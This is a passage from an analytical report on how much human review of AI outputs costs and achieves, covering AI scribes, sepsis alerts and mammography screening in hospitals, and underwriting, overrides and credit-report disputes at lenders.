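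Thirteen of the studies tested AI scribes, and workload generally fell. In one, 40 clinicians worked both with and without a scribe, in random order, and their combined workload score was 118 with it and 221 without. Across three studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.86 times the original odds. But Gong and colleagues calculate a range of 0.06 to 3.82 for a new hospital, so burnout there could also rise.

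Results for other tools were mixed. After a children's emergency department introduced a sepsis model, staff rated their workload at 57 out of 100, up from 43. Software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans did not significantly change radiologists' workload, but reading times rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. The review links the longer times to complex cases. Radiologists' diagnoses improved, so the extra time may have been justified. In a simulation of severe bleeding, clinicians rated their workload lower with software that guided the transfusion (57.1) than with paper guidance (64.5).

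The difference may arise because a scribe takes over a task clinicians already had, while an alert or a mark on a scan gives them something extra to check. The radiologist still has to read the whole scan, so under the break-even condition from *Queue & AI*, she spends the time for the full task plus the time for the check. Gong and colleagues also suggest that checking explains the increases, but this is still a hypothesis because no included study measured verification burden with a validated instrument. Clinicians who reported less work with a scribe may have been checking its notes efficiently or hardly checking them.

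The evidence for scribes also comes mostly from keen volunteers in American outpatient clinics, studied over two or three months, and two products dominate it. Gong and colleagues have moderate confidence that scribes reduce workload, low confidence that they reduce burnout, and very low confidence in the results for imaging tools and decision support. Even the moderate rating seems generous, because when they combined results for mental demand, probably the item closest to checking, the confidence interval included an increase in demand, and they rate that evidence as very low in their own table.

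### Notes and drafted replies

Studies that timed clinicians using scribes found smaller changes than the questionnaires might suggest. The best evidence in Gong and colleagues' review is a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Both scribes reduced reported task load. One cut documentation time by 9.5%, but the other did not change it significantly. So a scribe can make the work feel easier without saving measurable time, perhaps because correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one from scratch.

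Studies without a control group found savings of 0.9 minutes per appointment among 100 clinicians at Sutter Health, a Californian health system that has invested in the scribe's maker, and 2.8 minutes per appointment at a children's hospital in Ohio. With a saving of 2.8 minutes, a doctor could spend an extra minute comparing the note with her memory of the visit and still save 1.8 minutes.

In a British simulation, seven junior doctors took 27 seconds for a progress note with a scribe, compared with 128 seconds without one. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about 110 words in 27 seconds. If the notes were much longer than that and the 27 seconds included the check, the doctors can't have read every word. A hospital that sees a very large time saving should therefore check whether doctors are still reviewing the notes in full.

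Messages from patients raise the same question in another form. Some hospitals have a language model draft a reply, which the doctor can edit, send or discard. The doctor has to read the draft whether or not she uses it, so it helps to count reading and writing time separately. If reading a draft takes r seconds, doctors use a share u of the drafts, and each used draft saves w seconds of writing, drafts save time only if

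$$u\,w > r$$

In a five-week study of GPT-4 message drafts with 162 physicians, the average task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3. Gong and colleagues report an adoption rate of 20%. If that means doctors used one draft in five, and reading a draft takes 15 seconds, each used draft must save at least 75 seconds of writing to offset the time spent reading all five. A hospital that timed only the writing would miss the reading time and might report a saving when doctors were spending longer on messages overall. If it recorded only the total, longer reading could cancel out shorter writing and the drafts would appear to have no effect.

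The study compared physicians before and after the tool arrived and had no control group, so the lower task load could partly reflect enthusiasm for something new. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* (Sarraf and Ghasempour, 2025) is a smaller review of eight studies, two of which concerned the burden of messages. None of its six before-and-after or similar studies had a control group. Both reviews include the GPT-4 study, so their favourable conclusions about messages are not independent.

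### Extracting facts from records

Time savings are easier to interpret when researchers also measure accuracy. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports both from a study at Mount Sinai in New York. Reviewers filled in a research database with facts such as the date of a patient's diagnosis. The typical patient had about 280 notes. MedGemma, an open language model from Google, proposed values, each with a quotation from the record and a link to the note it came from. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed ten patients' records by hand and ten by checking and correcting the model's values.

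The median time per patient, including checking and correction, fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, with wrong or missing answers falling from 65 to 22 out of 207. The model alone had been right about 69% of the time in an earlier test on a somewhat different set of facts, so people using the model probably did better than either people or the model alone, as in the cases on Fok and Weld's list where an explanation let people verify the answer.

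The time saved depended on how hard the fact was to find. The median time for the date of diagnosis fell from about 65 seconds to 13, while smoking history took about as long either way. This fits the maze experiments, in which drawing the route helped mainly in large mazes. The link to the source saves the reviewer a search, so it helps little when she would have found the fact immediately.

The links helped her check the values the model had found, but the screen showed nothing when it missed one. In the earlier test, the model found no values for three of 12 variables, although the records contained some. To catch such omissions, the reviewer would have to search the notes herself, which is the work that took 9.4 minutes. Accuracy rose anyway, probably because people searching hundreds of notes by hand overlook even more. Neuse and colleagues want future versions to let reviewers add missing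 values directly, but reviewers would still have to find the values themselves.

Only four people took part, and a single clinician decided which answers were correct. The researchers also excluded the fifth of patients with the most notes and the fifth with the fewest, so the times may not hold for the longest records, where hospitals most need the help. An error in a research database doesn't immediately affect anyone's treatment, so a hospital might reasonably want slower checking before using such values for care.

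Advice saved much less time in risk assessment. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, asked 102 doctors to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke for nine invented patients and choose their treatment. Doctors took an average of 63.6 seconds per case with advice from a purported AI system and 72.8 seconds without it, a saving of about 13%. With the advice, they also classified the risk correctly more often, giving one additional correct answer for every 3.7 cases.

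A general practitioner, not an AI model, wrote this advice. Consultant cardiologists reviewed it, and the same experts settled the answer key, so a doctor could save time and raise her score just by agreeing with the advice. Participants mentioned the need to check recommendations against clinical guidelines for each patient. Both guidelines were available on the screen, but if opening one takes more than nine seconds, doing so for every patient would cancel out the time saved.

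| Task | Without the software | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts, per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −62% |
| Assessing cardiovascular risk, per case | 72.8 seconds | 63.6 seconds | −13% |
| Writing a note at Sutter Health, per appointment | 6.2 minutes | 5.3 minutes | −15% |
| Reading a prostate MRI scan | 15.7 minutes | 23.1 minutes | +47% |

The percentages come from very different studies, so the ranking is only suggestive. But the largest saving came where software took over a long search and left the person with a quick comparison. In the MRI study, radiologists still had to examine the scan as before, and then deal with the software's marks.

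### A second reading that software removed

A hospital can also save time by checking fewer cases. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening, and the MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which ones need the second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% went to a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance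 in breast screening* reports. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The table combines the final results with the reading counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues and the detection rates that Sánchez cites.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
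| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would then appear between screenings, either because radiologists had missed them or because they had grown since. Its preset limit was a 20% increase. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI-supported reading reduces these cancers.

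The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women, because sensitivity rises with every additional cancer found, whether or not finding it helped the woman. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found at screening or diagnosed between screenings. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. Even a 35% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would have been only about 0.6 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have made the woman ill, which is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

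The 44% is also a reduction in the number of readings. The reduction in time may have been smaller, because the software mostly removed second readings of low-risk examinations, which are probably quicker. Suppose a low-risk examination takes half a minute to read and a high-risk one takes a minute and a half. If ten of 100 examinations are high-risk, reading them all twice takes 120 minutes. Dropping the second reading of the 90 low-risk ones cuts the number of readings by 45% but the time by only 37.5%, to 75 minutes. A single reader may also take longer over an examination because nobody else will read it.

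Even so, MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a hospital can reduce its need for reviewers without finding fewer of the errors it cares about most. The trial lowered the number of human checks, the V in Naito's inequality, while still having a radiologist check every woman's mammogram. A breast screening programme can probably keep this reduction in workload, because it doesn't invite more women when reading takes less work. Some radiologists in MASAI may have followed wrong suggestions, as Dratsch's participants did, but overall they found more cancers with the system than without it.

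Other screening studies suggest that cancer detection depends less than one might expect on which readings are removed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every examination. AI and one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse. According to the review, ScreenTrustCAD's results should not be averaged with MASAI's because the two studies addressed different questions.

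### Rebuilding missing reasoning

A second radiologist can check a mammogram by looking at the same image, but the reader of an AI-written summary may lack the evidence to check it, because the software can leave out why a doctor made a decision. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, looked for accounts of this problem in 64 public Reddit threads containing 2,848 comments. They had planned to study AI-written discharge documents for newborn babies but found almost no discussion of them, so they compared threads about discharge with seven threads about AI documentation and communication.

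In one thread, a clinician in a rehabilitation unit described receiving an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the medicines the hospital had started, but the clinician couldn't tell why the patient was on an unusual combination of painkillers, why the hospital had chosen a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, whether the patient had had a seizure, or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The medication record already showed which drugs the patient had received. To continue the treatment safely, the clinician needed the reasons, and would have to get them from the original notes or from someone at the other hospital.

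This work is easy to miss in a time study because someone else does it. If the first hospital saves 10 minutes by approving a generated summary, and the rehabilitation unit spends 20 minutes finding out what the summary omitted, the first hospital's records show a saving, but the patient's care takes 10 minutes longer overall. The rehabilitation clinician also has less information, because she wasn't there when her colleague made the decision.

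The threads about newborns show that much of the reasoning behind a decision may never be recorded. One parent described a physician who wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube until the nurses persuaded him or her to keep it in another day. Atiku and colleagues point out that a summary drawn from the notes couldn't include what the nurses had seen if the notes left it out. A reviewer could check every sentence of the summary against the notes and still have to ask the nurses or the parents why the tube stayed in.

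Clinicians disagreed about whether the checking was worth it. One physician stopped using AI scribes because every note needed review and editing, and because writing notes helped the physician organise and check the clinical reasoning. Another always read the generated summaries, checked details and added what was missing, and estimated that the tool had at least halved the time the work took. Several people in the same thread valued links from each statement to its source note, as in the Mount Sinai system. One anaesthetist, who often had only minutes to review a complex child's record before an urgent operation, used the summary as a starting point for reading the record.

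These accounts are anonymous and unverified. The account of missing reasons comes mainly from the rehabilitation clinician's thread, so it points to a kind of checking that hospitals should time but doesn't show how common that checking is. The same caution applies to the prediction in the threads that managers would use any time saved to give clinicians more patients. If managers did this before measuring the checking that remains, they would count the same minutes twice, once for reviewing the output and once for seeing another patient.

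### What a fast approval can mean

Hospitals could try to measure checking from their logs. The Mount Sinai software recorded how long people spent on each patient and each fact. Prescribing systems, electronic records and insurers' claims-review systems can store similar times. But a fast approval may mean that the case was easy or that nobody checked it. A physician may correctly dismiss an alert in two seconds because she checked the patient at the bedside just before it appeared. Another may dismiss it just as quickly without reading it.

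A long viewing time doesn't prove that a doctor checked a note, since it may have stayed open while the doctor answered the phone. Times are most informative when they are too short for the work. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read, so a doctor who opens and signs it within ten seconds can't have read it all on that screen. This test doesn't work for a ten-word alert, because reading it takes only two or three seconds.

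Logs are more useful when a hospital compares them across cases. Reviewers who are checking should usually take longer when a case is difficult or the system is performing badly, as physicians using decision trees did in Chu and Chen's experiment. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on every case is less likely to be checking, though she may be working to a quota that forces that pace.

A hospital can also have a second clinician recheck random samples of the fastest approvals and the slower ones. If 5% of the fast approvals are wrong but only 1% of the slow ones, reviewers are probably hurrying through cases that need attention. If the fast approvals contain hardly any errors, the hurry has done little harm so far. But that could be because the reviewers recognised easy cases or because the system happened to be right. In the second case, the reviewers wouldn't catch the errors if the system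 got worse.

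## Records from lenders: manual underwriting, overrides and credit-file disputes

Lenders could run most of the studies that hospitals have run. Their systems can record when an underwriter opened a file, whether she departed from the score, and eventually whether the borrower repaid. But lenders publish very little of this data. The best public evidence comes from a few field experiments that measure repayment and profit. Those measures reveal little about how long an underwriter spends on a file or how many wrong outputs she corrects. Lending has no public counterpart to MASAI, or to Lyell's recordings of whether people opened the drug reference.

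Lenders have reason to keep their files private, since the files contain customers' finances and could reveal a lender's cut-offs and losses to competitors. Researchers therefore depend on companies agreeing to cooperate, and those with embarrassing results are probably less likely to agree. The public record in the United States is also shrinking. According to ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, will no longer publish complaints in consumers' own words.

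### The referral band

The wider the middle band of scores, between automatic refusal and automatic approval, the more files underwriters have to review. Suppose the invented lender receives 1,000 applications a week, spread evenly over scores from 0 to 100. It refuses applicants who score below 40, approves those who score 70 or more, and refers the 300 in between to underwriters. At 20 minutes a file, each point of the band takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of underwriting a week. The underwriters have 72 hours a week, so they have time for a band of about 21.6 points instead of 30.

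The lender can narrow the manual-review band by approving everyone who scores above 61.6 or by refusing everyone who scores below 48.4. Either change would remove 84 applications a week from review. Wrong approvals show up later as missed payments, but wrong refusals stay hidden. A manager who answers for loan losses therefore has a reason to raise the lower cutoff, even if that turns away more good customers than the number of bad ones the other option would let in.

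Reliable public figures on referral shares and handling times are hard to find. Khoei notes that the share of applications processed automatically varies considerably between lenders, and that some still rely mainly on people. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a blog post by the automation vendor dotData, claims that most underwriters can process 80 to 120 applications a month. In a 160-hour month, that is between 80 minutes and two hours per application, far more than the 20 minutes in the invented example. dotData has an interest in making manual work look slow, and an underwriter's month includes other duties. But if the claim is even roughly right, the invented lender would need several times as many underwriters to handle its 300 weekly referrals.

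### Giving lenders a slider

The value of a person's judgement depends on whether she knows something that the model doesn't. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested this with companies that extend trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. The companies already used an outside scoring firm's credit model in their monthly credit decisions. The researchers and the scoring firm added a slider to the firm's platform that let lenders adjust the score to reflect their own judgement. They gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of the lenders (Costello et al., 2019 working paper).

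Summarising the results in *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2021) reports that the slider led lenders to depart from the model's recommended credit line, and that these departures were followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. So lenders with the slider weren't simply cutting everyone's credit, which would have reduced both late payments and sales.

Lenders in the control group also made their own decisions and could presumably ignore the score, so the experiment doesn't strictly compare decisions made with and without human judgment. The slider gave lenders a convenient way to record their disagreement, and perhaps a reminder that they were allowed to disagree. The experiment also randomly assigned lenders rather than individual customers. Lenders chose which credit lines to change, probably the ones they knew most about, so the results don't mean that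 more overrides would bring more benefit.

A supplier often has information that a scoring firm lacks, such as a customer's recent change of management. Using it doesn't require the lender to understand the model or find a mistake in its calculation, which is encouraging when the score is opaque. But a lender who can't see the model's inputs may correct for something the score already includes, which is the double-counting problem from the X-ray experiment.

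A slider also leaves a better record than an approval code, because it can store how far the lender moved the score and in which direction. The scoring firm can later compare those adjustments with repayments. An organisation could use such a record to learn, with little effort, which reviewers and which kinds of case justify an override.

Encouragement alone may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) interviews Tian Lu of Arizona State University about a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, making people judge first showed no sign of helping. Loan officers may have had more information than one recording, but a university's own news page is a weak basis for explaining the difference.

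### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In a much larger experiment, removing the human underwriter improved results. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States when it introduced automated underwriting. The lender randomly assigned applications (140,000, according to the working paper) to its human underwriters or to the software. Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 100 of every 1,000 human-underwritten loans had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 software-underwritten loans would have.

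The profit figure needs more caution than the default figure. Software-underwritten loans carried higher interest rates, so part of the gain came from charging borrowers more, which isn't evidence of more accurate decisions. The researchers also had to estimate future defaults for loans that were still running.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the standard referral band, which sends people the applications that software can't clearly approve or decline. In Agarwal and Moehring's experiment on true and false statements, people helped most when the model's confidence was low, and they could search the web for new facts. But a model's confidence may be high on a risky loan, and an underwriter who has only the same file as the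 software adds little. A lender therefore has to test whether people improve decisions in its referral band.

For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 10% to 9.3%, a lender running that test would need about 30,000 loans underwritten each way. The invented lender refers 15,600 files a year, so it would need nearly four years even if every referral became a loan, and then it would have to wait to see which loans defaulted. Smaller lenders probably can't tell from repayments alone whether their underwriters are any good, which is another reason so little evidence exists.

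Jansen and colleagues offer an explanation based on incentives rather than attention or skill. The gap was wider around underwriting thresholds where an employee's interests could conflict with the lender's. Their slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research in which loan officers had incentives to manipulate the recorded facts to get applications approved. An underwriter with such incentives can introduce errors into a file that was correct when it reached her. In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) summarises the pattern by saying that human underwriters fall further behind when the gains from manipulation are highest.

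The experiment compared software with people who decided in its place. It didn't test people who could see the software's decision and overrule it, so it can't show whether such checking is worthwhile. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, with data from a small-business lender in China that has tried three arrangements. People decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the paper's slides. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions, starting from an AI recommendation.

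Chen and colleagues find that loan officers add more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions use more soft information, which can't be reduced to a number in the file, such as an owner's reputation. They add less when their own interests conflict with the lender's. This agrees with both earlier experiments and would explain how Costello's lenders could improve on a score while the car lender's underwriters did worse than one. However, the lender didn't choose its periods at random, and economic conditions changed between them.

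None of this evidence covers unusual times well. A model fitted to past loans may fail when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the pandemic, and some lenders may keep underwriters in case that happens. This is a sensible hypothesis, but those underwriters would need to handle enough ordinary files to keep their skills, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

### Disputes over credit files

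An underwriter who carefully reviews every referred application can still make the wrong decision if the credit file contains errors. She can check a stated income against a payslip, but she usually has no document that shows whether a debt belongs to the applicant or to someone with a similar name. In the United States, a separate dispute process is supposed to catch such errors, but it also involves too little checking.

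A consumer who finds an error can dispute it with the credit bureau, which must tell the furnisher, the company that supplied the entry. According to National Law Review's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Disputes*, the furnisher must then investigate, review the material the bureau sends and report back. The bureau has 30 days to confirm the entry or remove it. A furnisher that can't verify the entry must correct or delete it.

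This default favours the consumer in principle, because an entry that nobody has time to check should be deleted. But it also gives the furnisher a reason to answer "verified" after a superficial check, since the record of the debt would be deleted if it admitted that it couldn't check.

Bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through a shared electronic system, which reduces most of them to a code for the type of problem, such as "not his/hers", and sometimes a short comment. Until 2013 the system couldn't carry the consumer's documents. A furnisher's employee who sees only the code can do little except compare the consumer's details with the company's records, and if those records contain the error, she will confirm it as accurate.

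National Law Review describes *Ramones v. AR Resources*, in which a debt collector kept reporting 19 medical debts that the plaintiff said were his father's. He disputed them repeatedly, but the collector kept verifying them, even though the two men had different identifying information. Its staff failed to review the messages that came with the disputes, though reading them would have taken a few minutes. The jury awarded $80,000 in actual damages and $700,000 in punitive damages, which the court cut to $475,000.

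According to the CFPB's 2012 report *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System*, the three national bureaus received about eight million disputes in 2011 and passed about 85% of disputed items to furnishers. This count is old, but it is the best available. Investigating eight million disputes would occupy about 2,400 full-time staff at half an hour each, or about 160 at two minutes each. An industry that sells files on most American adults could afford even the larger number, so checking seems to be limited more by what bureaus and furnishers are willing to pay than by a shortage of people able to do it.

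For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how often credit files are wrong. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong and might affect their credit.

| Outcome | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error in at least one report | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
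| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit | 5% |

For a lender that wants to know how often a file error changes its decision, 5% is the closest figure, although people who apply for loans may differ from the FTC's volunteers. If that rate held for the hypothetical lender, about 50 of its 1,000 weekly applicants would have a file error that put them in the wrong category. Most of them would be outside the referral band, so no underwriter would review their files.

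A change to a report also doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, because a furnisher that fails to verify a correct entry has to delete it too. But some real errors remained after the dispute process. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and about 70% of them still believed that their reports were wrong. These consumers had expert help, so a refused applicant working alone would probably find fewer errors.

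### The suit against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian, one of the three national bureaus, on 7 January 2025 over what the CFPB called sham investigations. In the current complaint, summarised on its *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* case page, the CFPB alleges that Experian routinely just sent disputes to the furnisher and applied its answer, even when Experian had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. If that is true, only the furnisher checked these disputes, and it had more to lose from a correction than Experian did.

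Experian also allegedly reinstated debts it had deleted after a dispute, because it failed to recognize them when a new furnisher reported them. The consumer then had to dispute the debt again. A bureau that doesn't keep track of its corrections also makes more work for itself, since the same error can return as a new dispute.

Experian disputes the case and called it an untimely "attempt to legislate through enforcement", Law360 reports. The judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the case while the agency's new leadership reviewed it. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the CFPB dropped six other enforcement actions with credit-reporting claims but continued this one. In October 2025 the court denied Experian's latest motion to dismiss, and by mid-2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court has ruled on whether the allegations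 are true.

Equifax, another national bureau, has agreed to pay $30 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle similar claims about hard inquiries, the entries that appear when a lender pulls someone's report. Blessing, in *Equifax customers who disputed a hard inquiry*, describes the allegation that Equifax answered disputes with letters telling consumers to contact the creditor, and did not investigate or contact the creditor itself. Roughly three million people are eligible, so the settlement costs about $10 per person, which would pay for 20 minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. Penalties of this size give a bureau only a modest reason to investigate more carefully.

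Bureaus also face disputes that don't deserve much time. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. These complaints cover all kinds of financial companies and go to a regulator, so they don't measure disputes with bureaus, but they fit Naito's description of an institution that anyone can flood. If disputes grew at the same rate, a team with 50% more time than it needs would have no spare time after about seven months. If the 30-day default deletes whatever nobody checks, mass disputes can also remove accurate debts, which makes scores less reliable for every lender.

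In five federal circuits, a consumer who sues a furnisher over inaccurate reporting must show that the entry was "objectively and readily verifiable" as wrong. *Courts Signal Higher FCRA Bar For Identity Theft Claims* (Kiolbasa, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit adopted this standard in July 2026, after four other circuits. The standard spares furnishers from having to resolve disputes that depend on one person's word, but it gives the least help to people with errors that are hard to prove, such as some victims of identity theft.

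A credit score can be wrong even when the file behind it is correct. According to *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* (Koo, 2026), Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to consumers whose scores it had misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022. A lender that received only the score could not have recalculated it, and a consumer who checked every entry in her file might have found nothing to dispute. Equifax was much better placed to find the error because it could test its own software.

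### What British firms report about their systems

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms about their use of AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it.

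The regulators published the 2026 edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives its figures on AI agents, systems that can carry out actions as well as suggest them. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
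| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need a person's approval for some actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% used or expected within a year to use agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

The two figures of 2% measure different things, because the 2024 survey counted uses of AI and the 2026 survey counted firms. Neither measures the share of decisions that software makes alone. A bank might have 50 uses of AI, one of which approves or refuses a million loan applications a year. That use would be 2% of the bank's total but could account for nearly all its automated decisions about customers. An ordinary credit model with two cut-offs may also not count as an agent, so the low figure for autonomous agents is very weak evidence about lending.

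Judging by the 2026 figures, many firms also can't verify the AI systems they buy. About a third named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside systems. For outside systems that firms rated highly material, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only about half the firms reported ongoing monitoring. A contract doesn't help an underwriter recognise a faulty score, even if it can make the vendor pay for one. The firms that answered don't represent the whole sector, and they reported on their own practices, which may be worse than they described.

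Some banks have begun to doubt that individual review will hold up, though so far they have offered opinions, not measurements. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders and industry observers worry that bored staff will miss mistakes made by systems that are usually right. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with British firms in which several participants said that their traditional way of validating models, which emphasises understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results. A shortage of AI expertise may already be delaying projects in firms' risk departments, so the specialists who check whole models can become a bottleneck, just as underwriters who check single files can.

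In examples of good practice from October 2026, summarised in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA still asks firms to maintain meaningful human oversight and not to treat it as a box-ticking exercise. A lender could show that it meets this standard by publishing how many files it refers to underwriters, how long they take to review each one and how often their overrides turn out to be right.

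## Audits of whole systems by their outcomes

A hospital or lender can also audit a system by comparing thousands of its outputs with what later happened, instead of checking each case. This doesn't require anyone to know how the system reached its outputs, and the work doesn't increase with every new patient or applicant.

If a system's results are good enough, they can replace human review of each decision. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for retinal disease, in which no specialist reviewed the software's findings at the clinic. Among 900 people, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These results met the trial's preset targets for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

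### Three measures of a score

Discrimination is how well the scores separate people who have a condition from people who don't. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If the software is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% risk will have the condition. The number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients a clinician must examine to find one true case.

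The two invented hospitals below use the same software and flag every patient whom it puts at 30%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% predicted risk | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, had sepsis | 40 | 80 |
| Patients at 30% predicted risk | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, had sepsis | 60 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Number needed to evaluate | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Calibration is perfect at hospital A. At hospital B, the true risks are twice the predicted ones, yet the AUC is slightly higher than at hospital A. A vendor that quoted only the AUC would therefore not reveal the miscalibration to hospital B.

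The number needed to evaluate also depends on how common the condition is. If π is the share of patients who have it, then

$$\text{NNE} = 1 + \frac{(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}$$

If sepsis-detection software has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, clinicians examine about two flagged patients per detected case at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, and about five where 2% do. The same software creates more work per detected case at hospitals where sepsis is less common.

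### The first Epic model in Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) audited the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They compared its scores with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The AUC in Epic's internal documents was 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

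The study counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. Its published totals give the rest of this table by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, which implies eight evaluations per case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the researchers' higher estimates for two ways of alerting. With one alert per patient, when the score first passed the threshold, clinicians would evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually developed sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate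 109 to find one, which would take about nine hours at five minutes each.

Clinicians also found many of the cases themselves. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. These were the patients whom an alert might have helped.

A nurse could hardly have discovered the model's failure from her own shifts. Most of the flags she sees are false, but most would be false with a much better model too, and nothing alerts her to the patients the model missed. Sánchez notes that staff did not detect the failure in routine use.

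Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis onset, based on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. So two competent audits of the same model can produce different results because they use different ground truth.

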